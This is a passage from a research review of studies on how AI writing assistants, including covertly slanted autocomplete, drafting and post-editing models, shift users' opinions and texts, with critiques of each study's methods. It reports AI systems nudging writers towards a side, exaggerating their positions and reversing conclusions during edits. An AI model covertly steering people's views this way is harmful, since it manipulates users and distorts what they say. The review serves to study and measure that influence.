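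Jakesch and colleagues also argue that their design could understate the influence of a weak slant. Participants used the assistant once, whereas people use real tools repeatedly. Millions of people may use the same model, others read what they write with it, and developers may train later models on that text. This is possible, but a single session cannot show whether small effects build up. Regular users might become more susceptible or learn to ignore the suggestions, as many people do with advertisements.

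The choice of topic also limits how far the result generalizes. The researchers picked social media because people have mixed views about it and are willing to think it over. Someone with a settled position on abortion might react differently, and so might someone writing under their own name to people they know.

### The 2026 experiments

Three years later, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) tested several of these points in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. They ran two experiments with 2,582 people in total and registered their plans in advance. Four of the six authors had worked on the 2023 paper, so this is not an independent replication.

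In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone. Another received inline suggestions from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set to favour testing. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the suggestions were about 24 words long and that writers could accept them with the tab key. A third group had no autocomplete but read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing. The survey afterwards mixed the question about testing with questions on unrelated topics to make the purpose harder to guess.

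On a scale from 1 to 5, people who had written with the biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its side than people who had written alone. That difference could arise if half the group moved one step, say from "not sure" to a mild yes, or if one person in eight moved from one end of the scale to the other. The first seems much more likely.

If answers had a standard deviation of 1 to 1.5 points, which is common for a five-point question on which people disagree, half a point would be 0.33 to 0.5 standard deviations, larger than the shift of about 0.2 from the control group in 2023. The topic, the survey and the suggestions had changed along with the model, so the newer model may not explain the difference.

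The assistant in the first experiment favoured only one side, so the comparison with people who wrote alone includes any effect of simply having an assistant. The 2023 experiment made it possible to rule out that effect by using assistants that favoured opposite sides. The second experiment partly reduces this problem because its assistant leaned conservative on some topics and liberal on others.

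### Reading the arguments in a list

Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that people who read the arguments in a fixed list were influenced less than people who used the autocomplete. The two should have worked about equally well if the assistant persuaded people only by showing them arguments they had not thought of. The researchers conclude that part of the effect came from people working the assistant's views into their own writing.

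This comparison between a list of arguments and autocomplete suggestions is some of the most direct evidence that how arguments are delivered affects belief, since both came from the same model and took the same side. But the wording probably differed too, and the list appeared only once, before the essay, while suggestions kept appearing as people wrote. Some participants may have skimmed the list, whereas suggestions that appear in the middle of one's own sentence are hard to overlook. An assistant could have an advantage because people read more of what it produced.

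A closer test would record the suggestions one writer received and show the same sentences to another person in a side panel at the same moments. If the inline suggestions still had more influence, the likely reasons would be their position and the ability to accept them with a key. If the difference disappeared, attention and timing would explain it better.

Reading alone can also have an effect, despite the weaker result for the list. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, people only read a slanted summary, and their attitudes, intentions and policy preferences were closer to its side than those of people who saw no summary.

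### Attitudes measured weeks beforehand

In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant now ran on GPT-4. In an example from Science News, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant suggested adding that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

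The early survey replaces the recollections from 2023, and the gap of several weeks makes it less likely that participants still felt bound by their first answers. People who wrote with the assistant moved from their original positions towards its side, and the control group did not move.

The topics are a harder test of autocomplete's influence than social media, since many Americans have long-standing opinions on the death penalty. A shift on such questions weakens the objection that autocomplete can affect only barely formed opinions. Still, an average over four topics could combine a large effect on a less familiar issue, such as fracking, with a small one on the death penalty.

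### Warnings before and after

The second experiment also tested whether telling people about the bias would reduce the shift. Some participants received a warning before they began to write, and others learned about the bias immediately afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift, and co-author Mor Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that "nothing helped". Lead author Sterling Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team had expected the warning to work, partly because similar measures have had some success against misinformation.

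An experiment of this size can't quite establish that "nothing helped." If the 1,097 people had formed four equal groups and their answers had a standard deviation of 1 point, the comparison between warned and unwarned writers would have a margin of error of about 0.17 points. A warning that removed a quarter of a half-point shift could easily go undetected, but not one that removed the whole shift. The actual margin may have been smaller, because the researchers also knew what people had thought beforehand.

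The content of a warning probably matters as well. Science News compares the study's warning to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, while Naaman describes telling people that the AI was going to be biased. Neither mentions telling people which side the assistant would take. People who know only that a tool is biased cannot tell which way to correct for it, and may trust themselves to spot anything unfair. Roughly three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", so many would have seen nothing to correct.

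Because an explanation given immediately after writing failed to undo the shift, researchers cannot assume that a later one does. After the 2023 study, Jakesch and colleagues invited their participants to read an explanation of the experiment, with a link to arguments on both sides, and 1,469 people did so. This later explanation may have worked better because it offered both sides, or the shift may have faded by then anyway.

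Williams-Ceci suggests that a warning might have to appear beside each biased suggestion as the person writes, which would give them a reason to hesitate each time. However, the tool would first have to detect its own bias, and a company that had introduced the bias deliberately would have no reason to display the warning.

### People who accepted nothing

In the first experiment, about 30% of participants with autocomplete accepted none of its text. Dolan reports that the shift occurred among them too, and Williams-Ceci concludes that exposure to the suggestions "may be enough even if people resist using them". If this is right, being free to ignore a suggestion protects people less than it seems to. An acceptance rate would also underestimate a tool's influence, because people who never accept a suggestion would count as unaffected.

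Comparing participants by whether they accepted the assistant's text provides only suggestive evidence. Participants were randomly assigned to receive the assistant, but they chose whether to accept its text after seeing it. Those who refused every suggestion may differ from the rest in ways that also affect their opinions. The control group includes people who would have done the same, but they can't be identified because they were never shown any suggestions.

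Comparing people who refuse every suggestion with the whole control group can make an assistant seem to have persuaded them when it had no effect. Suppose that, without an assistant, average support for testing is 3.0. The 30% of people who would refuse every suggestion average 3.4, perhaps because committed supporters of testing prefer to use their own arguments, and the other 70% average about 2.8. If everyone now receives an assistant that favours testing, and it has no effect on the refusers, they still average 3.4, which is 0.4 points above the control group.

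The bias could equally run the other way. If opponents of testing are the ones who refuse the suggestions, refusers will score lower than the control group from the start, and a real effect on them will look too small or disappear. This may be the more realistic case, since in 2023 people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of what it suggested. It would make the reported shift more impressive, but nobody can be sure which kind of refuser was more common.

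The statement that the group moved by half a point, "including" those who accepted no suggestions, could mean only that these people were counted in the average. The average shift would also be about 0.5 if 30% of people didn't shift at all and the rest shifted by about 0.7. The second experiment allows a better check because each refuser's answer can be compared with the same person's answer from weeks before. Even then, refusing a suggestion may be a sign that the person's opinion has hardened since the first survey.

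A cleaner experiment would have one group see suggestions they could accept, a second see the same kind of suggestions with the tab key disabled, and a third write alone. Any difference between the second and third groups would be an effect of seeing the suggestions, because participants could not have chosen their group.

### Experiments with a neutral assistant

Two experiments on gender stereotypes include the neutral group that was missing in 2023. Liu, Lee and Bai (2026), in *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, asked 672 people to assess two equally qualified applicants, Jennifer and John, for a job as a financial analyst. Participants wrote about 150 words on each applicant. Pressing the tab key brought up phrases from GPT-4o, which participants had to request at least eight times but did not have to use. The phrases for John were always neutral, while those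 for Jennifer were neutral, stressed warmth, or stressed competence.

People accepted about three-quarters of the suggested phrases they saw, and about 40% of the words in the finished assessments came from the model. Compared with neutral phrases, the competence phrases raised the share of competence-related words about Jennifer by three percentage points, or roughly five words in an average-length assessment.

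Effects on judgments were less consistent. Participants who wrote with the competence phrases thought Jennifer less warm and less friendly, and fewer of them said they would enjoy working with her. More people trusted her to lead a difficult project after writing with the competence phrases than with the warmth phrases (98 versus 75, in groups of about 220), but the competence phrases did not differ reliably from the neutral ones. These results may overstate how much people's beliefs changed, because the assessments they had written stayed on the screen while they rated the applicants.

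The hiring decision differed little between groups. About 45% of participants chose Jennifer after competence phrases, 42% after neutral phrases and 40% after warmth phrases. The difference of about 5 percentage points between the competence and warmth groups could be due to chance. People who had seen or accepted more suggestions were not consistently more likely to choose her either, though this comparison has the same self-selection problem as the one among people who accepted nothing.

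Liu and colleagues emphasise their salary result, reporting that competence phrases eliminated Jennifer's disadvantage. On average, people offered her $984 less than John after neutral phrases and $356 less after competence phrases, and only the first gap was statistically significant. But that difference in significance does not establish that the two gaps differ. Warmth phrases also reduced the gap, to $671, although they should have left it unchanged or widened it if the assistant's lean were responsible. The salary result is therefore weak evidence without a direct comparison between the groups or another experiment.

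*Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026) used a chat assistant instead of inline suggestions. In a supervised laboratory, 123 students in Bangladesh each wrote a career plan for a fictional graduate, working from a biography in which only the name and pronouns varied. Some students worked without AI. The others had to send at least three prompts to a model with either instructions to judge by experience and skills or hidden instructions to follow gender stereotypes.

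A classifier then measured the share of sentences in each essay that described the graduate as independent, ambitious or successful. The share was 12 percentage points higher in essays about men than in essays about women when students wrote alone, 24 points higher with the stereotyping model, and only 3 points higher with the neutral one. The gap widened with the stereotyping model almost entirely because essays about women described less ambition and achievement.

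The measured effect can depend heavily on the comparison group. The stereotyping model widened the gap by 12 or 13 points compared with students who wrote alone, and by 21 points compared with students who used the neutral model. These estimates are rough, since each cell had about 20 essays. But an assistant without a planted slant may itself change what people write, so a group without AI is not a substitute for one with a neutral assistant.

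### Weak and missing effects

Some related experiments found little or no transfer of bias from the assistant to the writer. Hossain and colleagues report that Wambsganss and colleagues (2023) gave students German-language suggestions while they reviewed each other's work and found no significant gender bias in what the students wrote. The suggestions had no measurable bias either, so the result is little evidence of what a biased assistant would do, but it does suggest that AI suggestions need not introduce bias.

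In *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), Baumler and Daumé had people write stories with predictive text that suggested single words. According to Hossain and colleagues, the stories still tended towards common stereotypes when the suggestions went against them. Writers evidently brought their own associations, and single-word suggestions may be too weak to overcome them.

*When Stereotypes GTG* also found an effect beyond the traits that the suggestions specified. In one of three story settings, stories written with suggestions were less positive about a student called John than about one called Abby, but stories written without them were not. The model may have offered kinder phrases for Abby, or writers may have accepted kind phrases about her more readily. The other two settings showed no significant difference in how positive the stories were, so a study that tested only one setting could have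 found either result.

### How long the shift lasts

Jakesch and colleagues and Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured opinions soon after the writing task, and neither study tracked the shift over the following weeks or months. The early survey in the second 2026 experiment provides a baseline, but no evidence of whether the shift lasted. Discussing the ethics of their experiment, Jakesch and colleagues called the shift "likely transient" and no greater than what people ordinarily experience from advertising.

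The practical importance of the result depends heavily on how long the shift in opinion lasts. Naaman told Science News that changing 20,000 minds in Pennsylvania could flip an election. A shift that fades by the next morning would do that only if people saw the same slant again shortly before they voted. Autocomplete could repeat the slant, since it appears whenever someone writes an email or a post, but most of those messages have nothing to do with the election. To find out whether repeated use has a lasting effect, researchers would have to give people a slanted tool for several weeks, switch it off, and ask for their opinions again after a delay.

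## What writers and programmers do when a suggestion appears

How long an assistant's influence lasts may depend on what produces it. Someone could remain persuaded by a convincing argument for years but forget by the evening a topic that merely happened to be on their mind. It is hard to tell these cases apart from finished texts and survey answers, so researchers have also studied how people write and program, by replaying writing sessions with the writer, analysing keystroke logs, and having programmers label recordings of their own work.

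### Five explanations

The weaker result for the fixed list in the 2026 experiment is evidence against the simplest explanation, that the assistant supplies arguments the writer had not considered. If that explanation were right, familiar arguments should have little effect. Jakesch and colleagues also expected new information to change opinions gradually over the course of a text, but their participants' writing favored the assistant's position from the first sentence. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a slanted first sentence doesn't necessarily mean the writer's opinion has changed.

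Writers may also defer to the assistant because it seems expert. If so, the shift should be largest among people who think it knowledgeable, and should shrink if they learn it is unreliable. In the 2023 experiment, 84% of those who shared the assistant's opinion called it knowledgeable. Jakesch and colleagues also considered whether participants went along with the assistant out of politeness, as they might with a human helper, but found little sign of this in participants' comments.

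Williams-Ceci mentioned three other possibilities to Dolan, all starting from the act of writing. Under *self-perception*, people work out what they think partly from what they have written. This should most affect people without a firm opinion, and have less effect on those who attribute the words to the assistant. *Cognitive dissonance* is the discomfort people feel when they have written something they don't believe, which they can relieve by changing the belief. It should affect people who disagreed with the text they produced, especially if they felt free to write something else.

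Under *biased scanning*, the suggested side comes to mind more easily when the person is later asked for an opinion. This could happen to someone who accepted none of the suggested text, and it would probably fade as the suggestions faded from memory. Williams-Ceci said the 2026 experiments were not designed to determine which of these mechanisms was responsible.

### Replaying the writing session

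For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues gave 19 people a task much like the one from 2023, with an assistant that argued for or against social media. Immediately afterwards, they interviewed each person while replaying the session, including the text, the cursor and every suggestion. The interviewer paused the replay at moments such as when a suggestion appeared and asked what the writer had been thinking. A replay helps people remember, but some of the questions, such as "What did this suggestion make you think?", presupposed that the suggestion had made them think something.

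The researchers describe three stages. The suggestion first captures the writer's attention, often while they are still planning a sentence. The writer then decides whether to include it, mostly by asking whether they agree with it, and often accepts text that merely does not contradict their views. Finally, they personalise it by changing the wording or adding an example from their own life. The researchers call this "reactive writing" because writers respond to the model's ideas instead of searching their memory for their own.

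One participant, P7, had planned to write about how social media connects people with shared interests, such as hobbies or philosophical debates. As P7 began typing, the assistant suggested similar text that was favourable to social media. P7 found the sentences "a little generic" but accepted some because they did not contradict the plan. P7 then deleted "overall" from the claim that social media is good for society overall, unsure that the benefits outweighed the harms. P7 also added a personal experience to explain how social media connects people. When asked, P7 denied that the assistant had any influence, having rejected some of its suggestions.

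P7 probably would have written something favourable anyway. P15 had also planned to write mostly about the benefits, but was given the critical assistant and wrote about fake news, mental health and harassment because its suggestions "weren't wrong". P15 reworded the suggestions to avoid copying, but said the ideas were the same.

Some writers resisted the suggestions. P6, a trained writer, tried to type fast enough to keep them from appearing. P5 disagreed with the favourable assistant and wanted to argue against it, so its suggestions still influenced which points P5 addressed.

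### What the logs add

The researchers reanalyzed the logs of the 2023 experiment to look for the same pattern in more people. They kept 1,291 of the 1,506 sessions, excluding those with damaged records or extreme writing times. Because this analysis uses old data, it is not a replication of the earlier result.

People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, in roughly 250 seconds instead of 269. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds. The researchers calculated that the control group's pauses would have triggered suggestions for only 72 seconds, and concluded that people spent at least the extra 37 to 42 seconds evaluating them. The significance tests for the time saved may contain an error, since they list 1,512 degrees of freedom, which should be slightly below the number of sessions.

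A language model then sorted the writing and the suggestions into 20 topics. In the critical group, addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the suggestions and 14.5% of the finished texts. Across all topics and both assistants, when a topic's share of the suggestions was one percentage point higher, its share of the finished text was on average 0.64 points higher. Part of this link is unavoidable, because the finished text includes the suggestions people accepted. But in the text people typed themselves, the difference was still 0.24 points.

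The researchers also looked at individual writers:

| | All text | Text the writer typed |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of covering a topic after seeing at least one suggestion on it, compared with seeing none | 3.97 times | 1.65 times |
| Extra words on a topic per suggestion seen | 4.43 | 1.95 |

Multiplying the odds by 1.65 would raise a 20% chance of writing about a topic to 29%. But a writer can take up the assistant's topic without agreeing with it, for example by answering a suggestion about online bullying with an argument that bullying is rare.

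### Does the writer lead the model?

Autocomplete continues what the writer has already typed. If someone types that teenagers can't put their phones down, the model will probably suggest something about addiction. The log will then contain a suggestion and self-typed text on the same topic, even if the writer never read the suggestion. The regressions in *Reactive Writers* use topic totals for the whole session, regardless of whether the suggestion or the writer's text came first, and do not adjust for what the writer had already typed.

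The result for self-typed text could arise even if the model only mildly tended to follow what the writer was saying. Suppose that suggestions influence nobody, and that the model's suggestions mention addiction for 50% of the people who write about it themselves and 38% of those who don't. The odds ratio would be (0.50/0.50) ÷ (0.38/0.62), or about 1.63, almost exactly the ratio the researchers found.

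Some topics, such as friends and family, are also obvious choices for both people and models. A regression that pools all topics would therefore find a correlation between the suggestions and the writing even if neither the writers nor the model saw the other's text. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because each writer contributes many topics and the published formulas treat these as independent.

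People were randomly assigned an assistant, so both groups should have started with much the same ideas. Yet people with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections, and those with the critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness. Writers steering the model cannot explain that difference. But the comparison uses complete texts, including accepted suggestions. The evidence that the assistant also influenced what people typed themselves comes mainly from the interviews and regressions, and the researchers describe their work as "not strictly causal".

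Researchers could use the same logs for a better test, such as comparing the text that the two randomly assigned groups typed themselves on each topic. A new experiment could go further by randomizing the topic of each suggestion and recording what the writer typed next.

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) provides some evidence that AI suggestions influence what people write. In the experiment, 47 people wrote both with and without an AI suggestion, and the researchers measured how closely each text resembled the AI's. The unaided texts show how much similarity would arise anyway. With a suggestion, people used more of the AI's words and more often expressed the same sentiment about the same aspect of the subject. Similarity in overall meaning also rose, but that increase could be due to chance. The differences came mainly from an analytical task in which the AI supplied a complete answer,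 which gives writers less opportunity to steer the AI than autocomplete does.

### Programmers who accept first and check later

Programmers can check a suggestion by running it. *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied how programmers used an early version of GitHub Copilot, which suggested code inline. Twenty-one programmers worked on a task for up to about 20 minutes, then watched a recording of the session. The recording was split into short segments wherever a suggestion had appeared or been accepted or rejected, and the programmers labelled each segment with one of 12 activities.

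Verifying suggestions took 22.4% of the average session, more than any other activity. Writing new code took 14%. All activities specific to Copilot, including verifying, waiting for and editing suggestions and writing prompts, took 51.5%. The study had no group working without Copilot, so it cannot show how much other work these activities replaced. Eleven of the 21 participants had never used Copilot before, and they may have checked suggestions more than regular users would.

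In 61 segments, programmers reported "deferring thought", or accepting a suggestion without fully checking it and planning to check it later. They sometimes had good reason to wait, because Copilot displayed suggestions in plain grey and added the colours that make code easier to read only once the programmer accepted them. It also often suggested one line at a time, and a line might call a function that Copilot would not suggest until several lines later.

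Programmers later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted before checking, compared with 18% of those they had checked first. They verified about half of the suggestions they had accepted unchecked (53.2%) immediately after accepting them. The figures do not show whether they checked the rest later or not at all. Counting the work done after acceptance raised the average checking time for suggestions accepted unchecked from about 3 seconds to 15.

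The labels may also make programmers look more careful than they were. "Deferring thought" included an intention to check the code, and no label described accepting code without intending to check it. Participants could write in their own label but did so only three times.

### Watching a coding agent

Newer tools can change several files and run commands before the programmer responds, so programmers do more of their checking by following the agent's work and inspecting the result. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), developers watched the agent work in real time for 84% of their prompts and reviewed its explanations or the list of code changes after 75% of its responses.

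The time people spend reviewing an assistant's output varies with the tool, the task and the user. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) used labelled recordings of developers working on projects they knew well. When AI was allowed, the developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, although 75% said they read every line of it. In *Screen Reader Programmers in the Vibe Coding Era* (2025), programmers who relied on screen readers spent 11.7 of the 38 minutes of their own programming effort examining the assistant's responses. These figures do not show a trend, because the studies defined reviewing differently and observed very different people.

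Time spent reviewing is also an imperfect measure of understanding. Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, asked ten experienced developers to extend an unfamiliar application with a Copilot agent, and then to explain how they had worked and what the new code did. One developer's program passed 112 of 136 automated tests, but the developer scored 0 out of 14 for understanding and admitted not really looking at any files. This developer used almost 30% of their prompts to ask the agent to check its own work. Another developer scored 10 for understanding, though their program passed only 31 tests.

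The developers who most often asked the agent for checks spent the least time running tests themselves. Some of them also spent the most time reviewing its output, but on average the group explained the code less well than those who watched the agent work and tested the application. Only ten people took part, so these are case descriptions, but they show that a person can submit working code without knowing what it does.

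### Which explanations fit

Biased scanning fits the interviews best, because the suggestions seem to have affected which considerations came to mind. P15 described the suggested problems as ones "we know are real issues", so they were hardly new information. P1 reported thinking less about the advantages of social media after a suggestion turned their thoughts to the disadvantages. P16 would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the assistant, though both are familiar subjects.

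Deference seems to explain why some people stopped checking suggestions. P1 took the assistant's vocabulary as a sign that it had researched the topic, and after about four sentences began accepting suggestions without reading them to the end. In terms of the earlier model of checking, the fluent prose made P1 think suggestions were less likely to be wrong or unwanted. But other participants admired the writing without treating it as expert advice, and some found it unoriginal.

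The evidence is less helpful on self-perception and dissonance. P2 noticed having moved away from a neutral position and "was fine with it", which counts slightly against dissonance, though someone who had resolved a conflict by changing their mind would also feel fine. Most writers accepted text they agreed with or did not object to, so they often had little conflict to resolve. The habit of personalising suggestions fits self-perception, since someone who supports the model's claim with their own anecdote has more reason to regard the claim as theirs. But thinking of an anecdote also keeps the claim in mind, as biased scanning requires.

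If the attitudes of people who accepted no suggestions did shift, biased scanning is an obvious explanation. Self-perception could also explain it, because they may have typed the suggested ideas in their own words and then inferred their opinions from what they wrote. To help separate the two, an experiment could ask half the participants to list arguments for the other side after writing and before giving their opinion. This should reduce a shift caused by biased scanning but have less effect on one caused by self-perception, because the text would stay the same.

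The interviews and topic analysis leave a larger gap because they cover only how people arrive at the views they *express*. The researchers did not test whether writers who saw more suggestions on a topic, or elaborated on them more, also had larger changes in the views they *held*. The idea that writing about addiction leads people to think worse of social media is still an inference from the earlier experiments.

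### Why feeling in control proves little

The writers in the interviews felt in charge because they could reject or edit any suggestion, but they did not control which ideas the assistant offered. A writer who sees five criticisms of social media and rejects two has made a choice, but is still left with only criticisms. P2 and P7 both felt in control, though only P7's text kept roughly its original direction, so feeling in control does not show whether a writer's text kept its direction.

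Feeling in control may even make people less careful. P2 was comfortable accepting suggestions partly because P2 could always undo them. But a writer has to notice that a sentence is slanted before deciding to undo it, and participants in the 2026 experiments tended not to notice, according to Scientific American.

People can misjudge an assistant's effect even on something as concrete as their own working time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* randomly assigned whether developers could use AI on each task. Developers estimated afterwards that AI had made them 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with it. Newer tools may well save such developers time, but the error shows how unreliable these impressions can be. People probably find it harder to notice a change in their own opinions, because they can't check it against a clock.

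## Experiments with assistants given no side to argue

In most of the autocomplete experiments, researchers had secretly told the assistant which side to favour. Ordinary assistants usually have no such instruction, so those results might be weak evidence about them. Other researchers have therefore tested models whose only task was to draft, improve or complete a person's text. These studies mainly show whether the finished text still expresses what its author thinks.

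### Drafting from a rating, a list or a paragraph

In the main study of *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, 1,501 UK adults recorded their views on three political propositions before seeing any AI text. For each proposition, Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a new paragraph based only on the participant's agreement rating, their bullet-point reasons or their finished paragraph. The researchers randomly assigned both the model and the kind of input.

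Writers had to edit the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they changed only 23% of the paragraphs, most of them lightly. Some may have left the text alone out of inertia, because a full draft acts as a default. When the researchers then asked which paragraph they would use to explain their opinion to someone, writers chose the AI's over their own in 63% of cases, which inertia doesn't explain well. In about half of those cases, they said the AI's paragraph reflected their opinion better.

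A separate group of 10,017 readers judged the writers differently depending on the version. On scales from 0 to 100, the AI paragraphs made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme in their politics, 7.8 points more confident and 9.6 points more optimistic. They also made writers seem better educated and richer. Writers liked some changes, such as seeming clearer, but most disliked the idea of seeming more extreme.

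The researchers compared readers' impressions with the writers' own answers to the same questions and found that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate. They made this comparison because a clumsy writer can hold a firm opinion, so the AI paragraph might have conveyed the writer's view more accurately.

The distortion depended heavily on what the model had to work with:

| What the model received | Average change across 20 scales (points) |
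|---|---|
| Rating only | 10.5 |
| Bullet points | 10.2 |
| Full paragraph, to "improve" | 6.0 |
| Full paragraph, to "rewrite" | 4.8 |

Giving the model a finished paragraph roughly halved the distortion, while giving it the writer's reasons hardly helped. Bullet points produced the largest exaggeration of how extreme the writer seemed. This may be because the model can infer from a rating of 60 that the writer only mildly agrees, but may not be able to infer from a list of reasons how convinced the writer is. A product that asks for "key points" before drafting may therefore preserve the user's arguments but overstate the conclusion. The distortion averages also include qualities such as clarity, so they don't measure only misstated opinions.

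The choice of model made almost no difference. The average change was 8.8 points for Claude, 8.7 for DeepSeek and 8.6 for ChatGPT. All three were leading models from the same period, so the comparison cannot show what a much more capable model would do. The kind of input, which a product's designer can choose, mattered far more than the choice of model.

Someone who gives a real product only a rating has no text of their own to compare against, and might edit even less than these writers did. People writing under their own name, with a job or reputation at stake, might edit more.

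### Attempts to reduce the exaggeration

A follow-up with 669 writers tested whether people accepted the exaggeration because they didn't know it could happen. Some writers saw a notice that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, which is more specific than a general warning that AI makes mistakes. They edited the AI text no more often and liked it just as much. The notice described a general tendency, so writers still had to find the exaggeration in the paragraph in front of them.

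The researchers then tried changing the text itself in a study with 769 new writers. Without any intervention, AI assistance made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position reduced this to 6.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The exaggeration fell to 3.4 points when the model wrote several drafts and the system picked the one whose apparent position it predicted would be closest to that of the writer's own paragraph.

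However, writers preferred these more faithful drafts to their own text only 49% of the time, compared with 59% for ordinary AI drafts. The faithful drafts also made the writers seem less clear and confident than the ordinary ones did. A company that selects models by what users like would have a reason to keep the exaggeration.

### Posts that drift towards one side

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) examined whether AI models shift texts towards one side of an issue, rather than making supporters sound more supportive and opponents more opposed. They gave nine models texts on 13 contested topics, asking them to turn one-sentence arguments into social media posts and to improve existing Twitter posts. They told the models to keep the user's "voice and meaning".

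Five classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories, scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by its similarity to texts that people had labelled. The drift is the score after editing minus the score before. When Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, edited posts to improve them, the posts drifted in favour of feminism, legal abortion and acknowledging climate change, and against atheism. They also drifted in favour of both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, which a simple left-wing lean would not explain. Some of the drift may come from a general preference for upbeat prose.

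The main estimates leave out posts that changed sides altogether, because few people would publish text that contradicts them. The researchers counted these separately. The table gives percentages for Gemma and for GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model:

| Topic and task | Gemma: against to for | Gemma: for to against | Luna: against to for | Luna: for to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism (improving) | 60.8 | 0.4 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
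| Climate change (improving) | 56.7 | 6.4 | 14.9 | 0.6 |
| Donald Trump (improving) | 7.7 | 7.9 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Atheism (improving) | 1.3 | 19.3 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| Gun control (drafting) | 31.6 | 0.2 | 20.8 | 0.6 |
| Death penalty (drafting) | 0.3 | 21.8 | 1.6 | 11.2 |

After Gemma's edits, almost all posts by supporters of feminism counted as favourable, but so did 61% of posts by opponents. If people published such edits without reading them, a post's stance would depend only weakly on its author's view. After Luna's edits, 19% of opponents' posts counted as favourable, so the stance still depended largely on the author's view.

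Some of these reversals are obvious. One model turned a sarcastic post tagged as calling climate change a hoax into an earnest call for climate action. In other cases, the score may have changed more than the opinion did. One Clinton voter jokingly asked the campaign to stop emailing. The AI version was more enthusiastic, and its score rose from 0.72 to 0.98, although the voter planned to vote for Clinton in both versions.

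The researchers did not check the rewritten posts with human readers. The classifiers were right about 87% of the time on the original Twitter posts, and 82% of the time on those about feminism. They might also classify a hostile post as favourable once a model had removed the insults. When the researchers tested the scores by telling Gemma to support conservative or liberal views, the scores moved in the expected directions. This shows that the scores respond to a real slant, but a classifier that scores politeness as support could pass the same test.

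A model's stated opinion only roughly predicts how it will edit. Across models and topics, the correlation between stated opinion and drift in the edited posts was 0.41, where 1 would be a perfect match. On atheism, the models made favourable statements when asked directly but tended to make other people's posts less favourable.

### Neutral essays and grammar corrections

Assistants may also move people's writing towards neutrality. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to a chat assistant. Essays that took no side were 69% more common among people who had the assistant generate much of their text than among people without one. The 28 people who used it lightly or not at all wrote essays much like those of people without access.

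Participants chose how much to use the assistant, so those with no firm opinion may have relied on it most and would have written neutral essays anyway. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who did not would avoid this problem. If the assistant did cause some of the neutrality, the results may differ from those of the UK experiment because the models received different input. In the UK experiment, the model always received the writer's rating, reasons or paragraph, whereas someone who asks for an essay about money and happiness may never mention a view.

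Abdulhai and colleagues also had three models edit 86 essays on self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. One student had concluded that the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks, and a model asked only to correct the grammar changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The model had also received an expert's comments on the essay, which may have prompted changes beyond grammar. However, the researchers found that such comments generally helped to limit changes in meaning.

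Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, analysed more than 880,000 texts and found that polishing and rewriting kept the core content but reduced variety in style, with differences in writing complexity falling by 21–50%. This can fit with evidence that editing changes meaning, since an edited essay can keep its topic and most of its arguments while a few changed words reverse the conclusion.

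### A lean from one line of instructions

A company can also make an assistant favor one side without naming it. On the social network X, users can press a button to have the model Grok explain a post. Tsirtsis and colleagues ran the published instructions behind this button on 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. They estimated that Grok's points of context supported the post's view 24 percentage points more often for posts opposing abortion rights than for posts supporting them (95% credible interval 9 to 38).

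The researchers then removed each of the four content guidelines in turn. One was an instruction to give "truthful and based insights" and to challenge mainstream narratives where necessary. Including it widened the gap by about 20 points, and the gap that remained without it could have been due to chance. The model and the button stayed the same, so the wording of the instructions accounts for most of this lean. The test covered one topic and posts from 2016, and did not measure whether the explanations changed anyone's mind.

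### From edited posts to collective opinion

To estimate what drifting edits could do to a whole network, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard model of social influence. Each person starts with an opinion between 0 and 1 and repeatedly updates it:

new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion in contacts' posts

Here λ is stubbornness, the weight people give their starting opinion. The AI edits each post before others see it. In the simplest version, an opinion x becomes

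f(x) = m × x + (1 − m) × ν

where ν is the position towards which the AI pulls everyone, and a smaller m means a stronger pull. If everyone uses the AI, is equally stubborn and has as much influence on others as others have on them, the average opinion eventually shifts by

long-run shift = one-off shift × (1 − λ) / [1 − m(1 − λ)]

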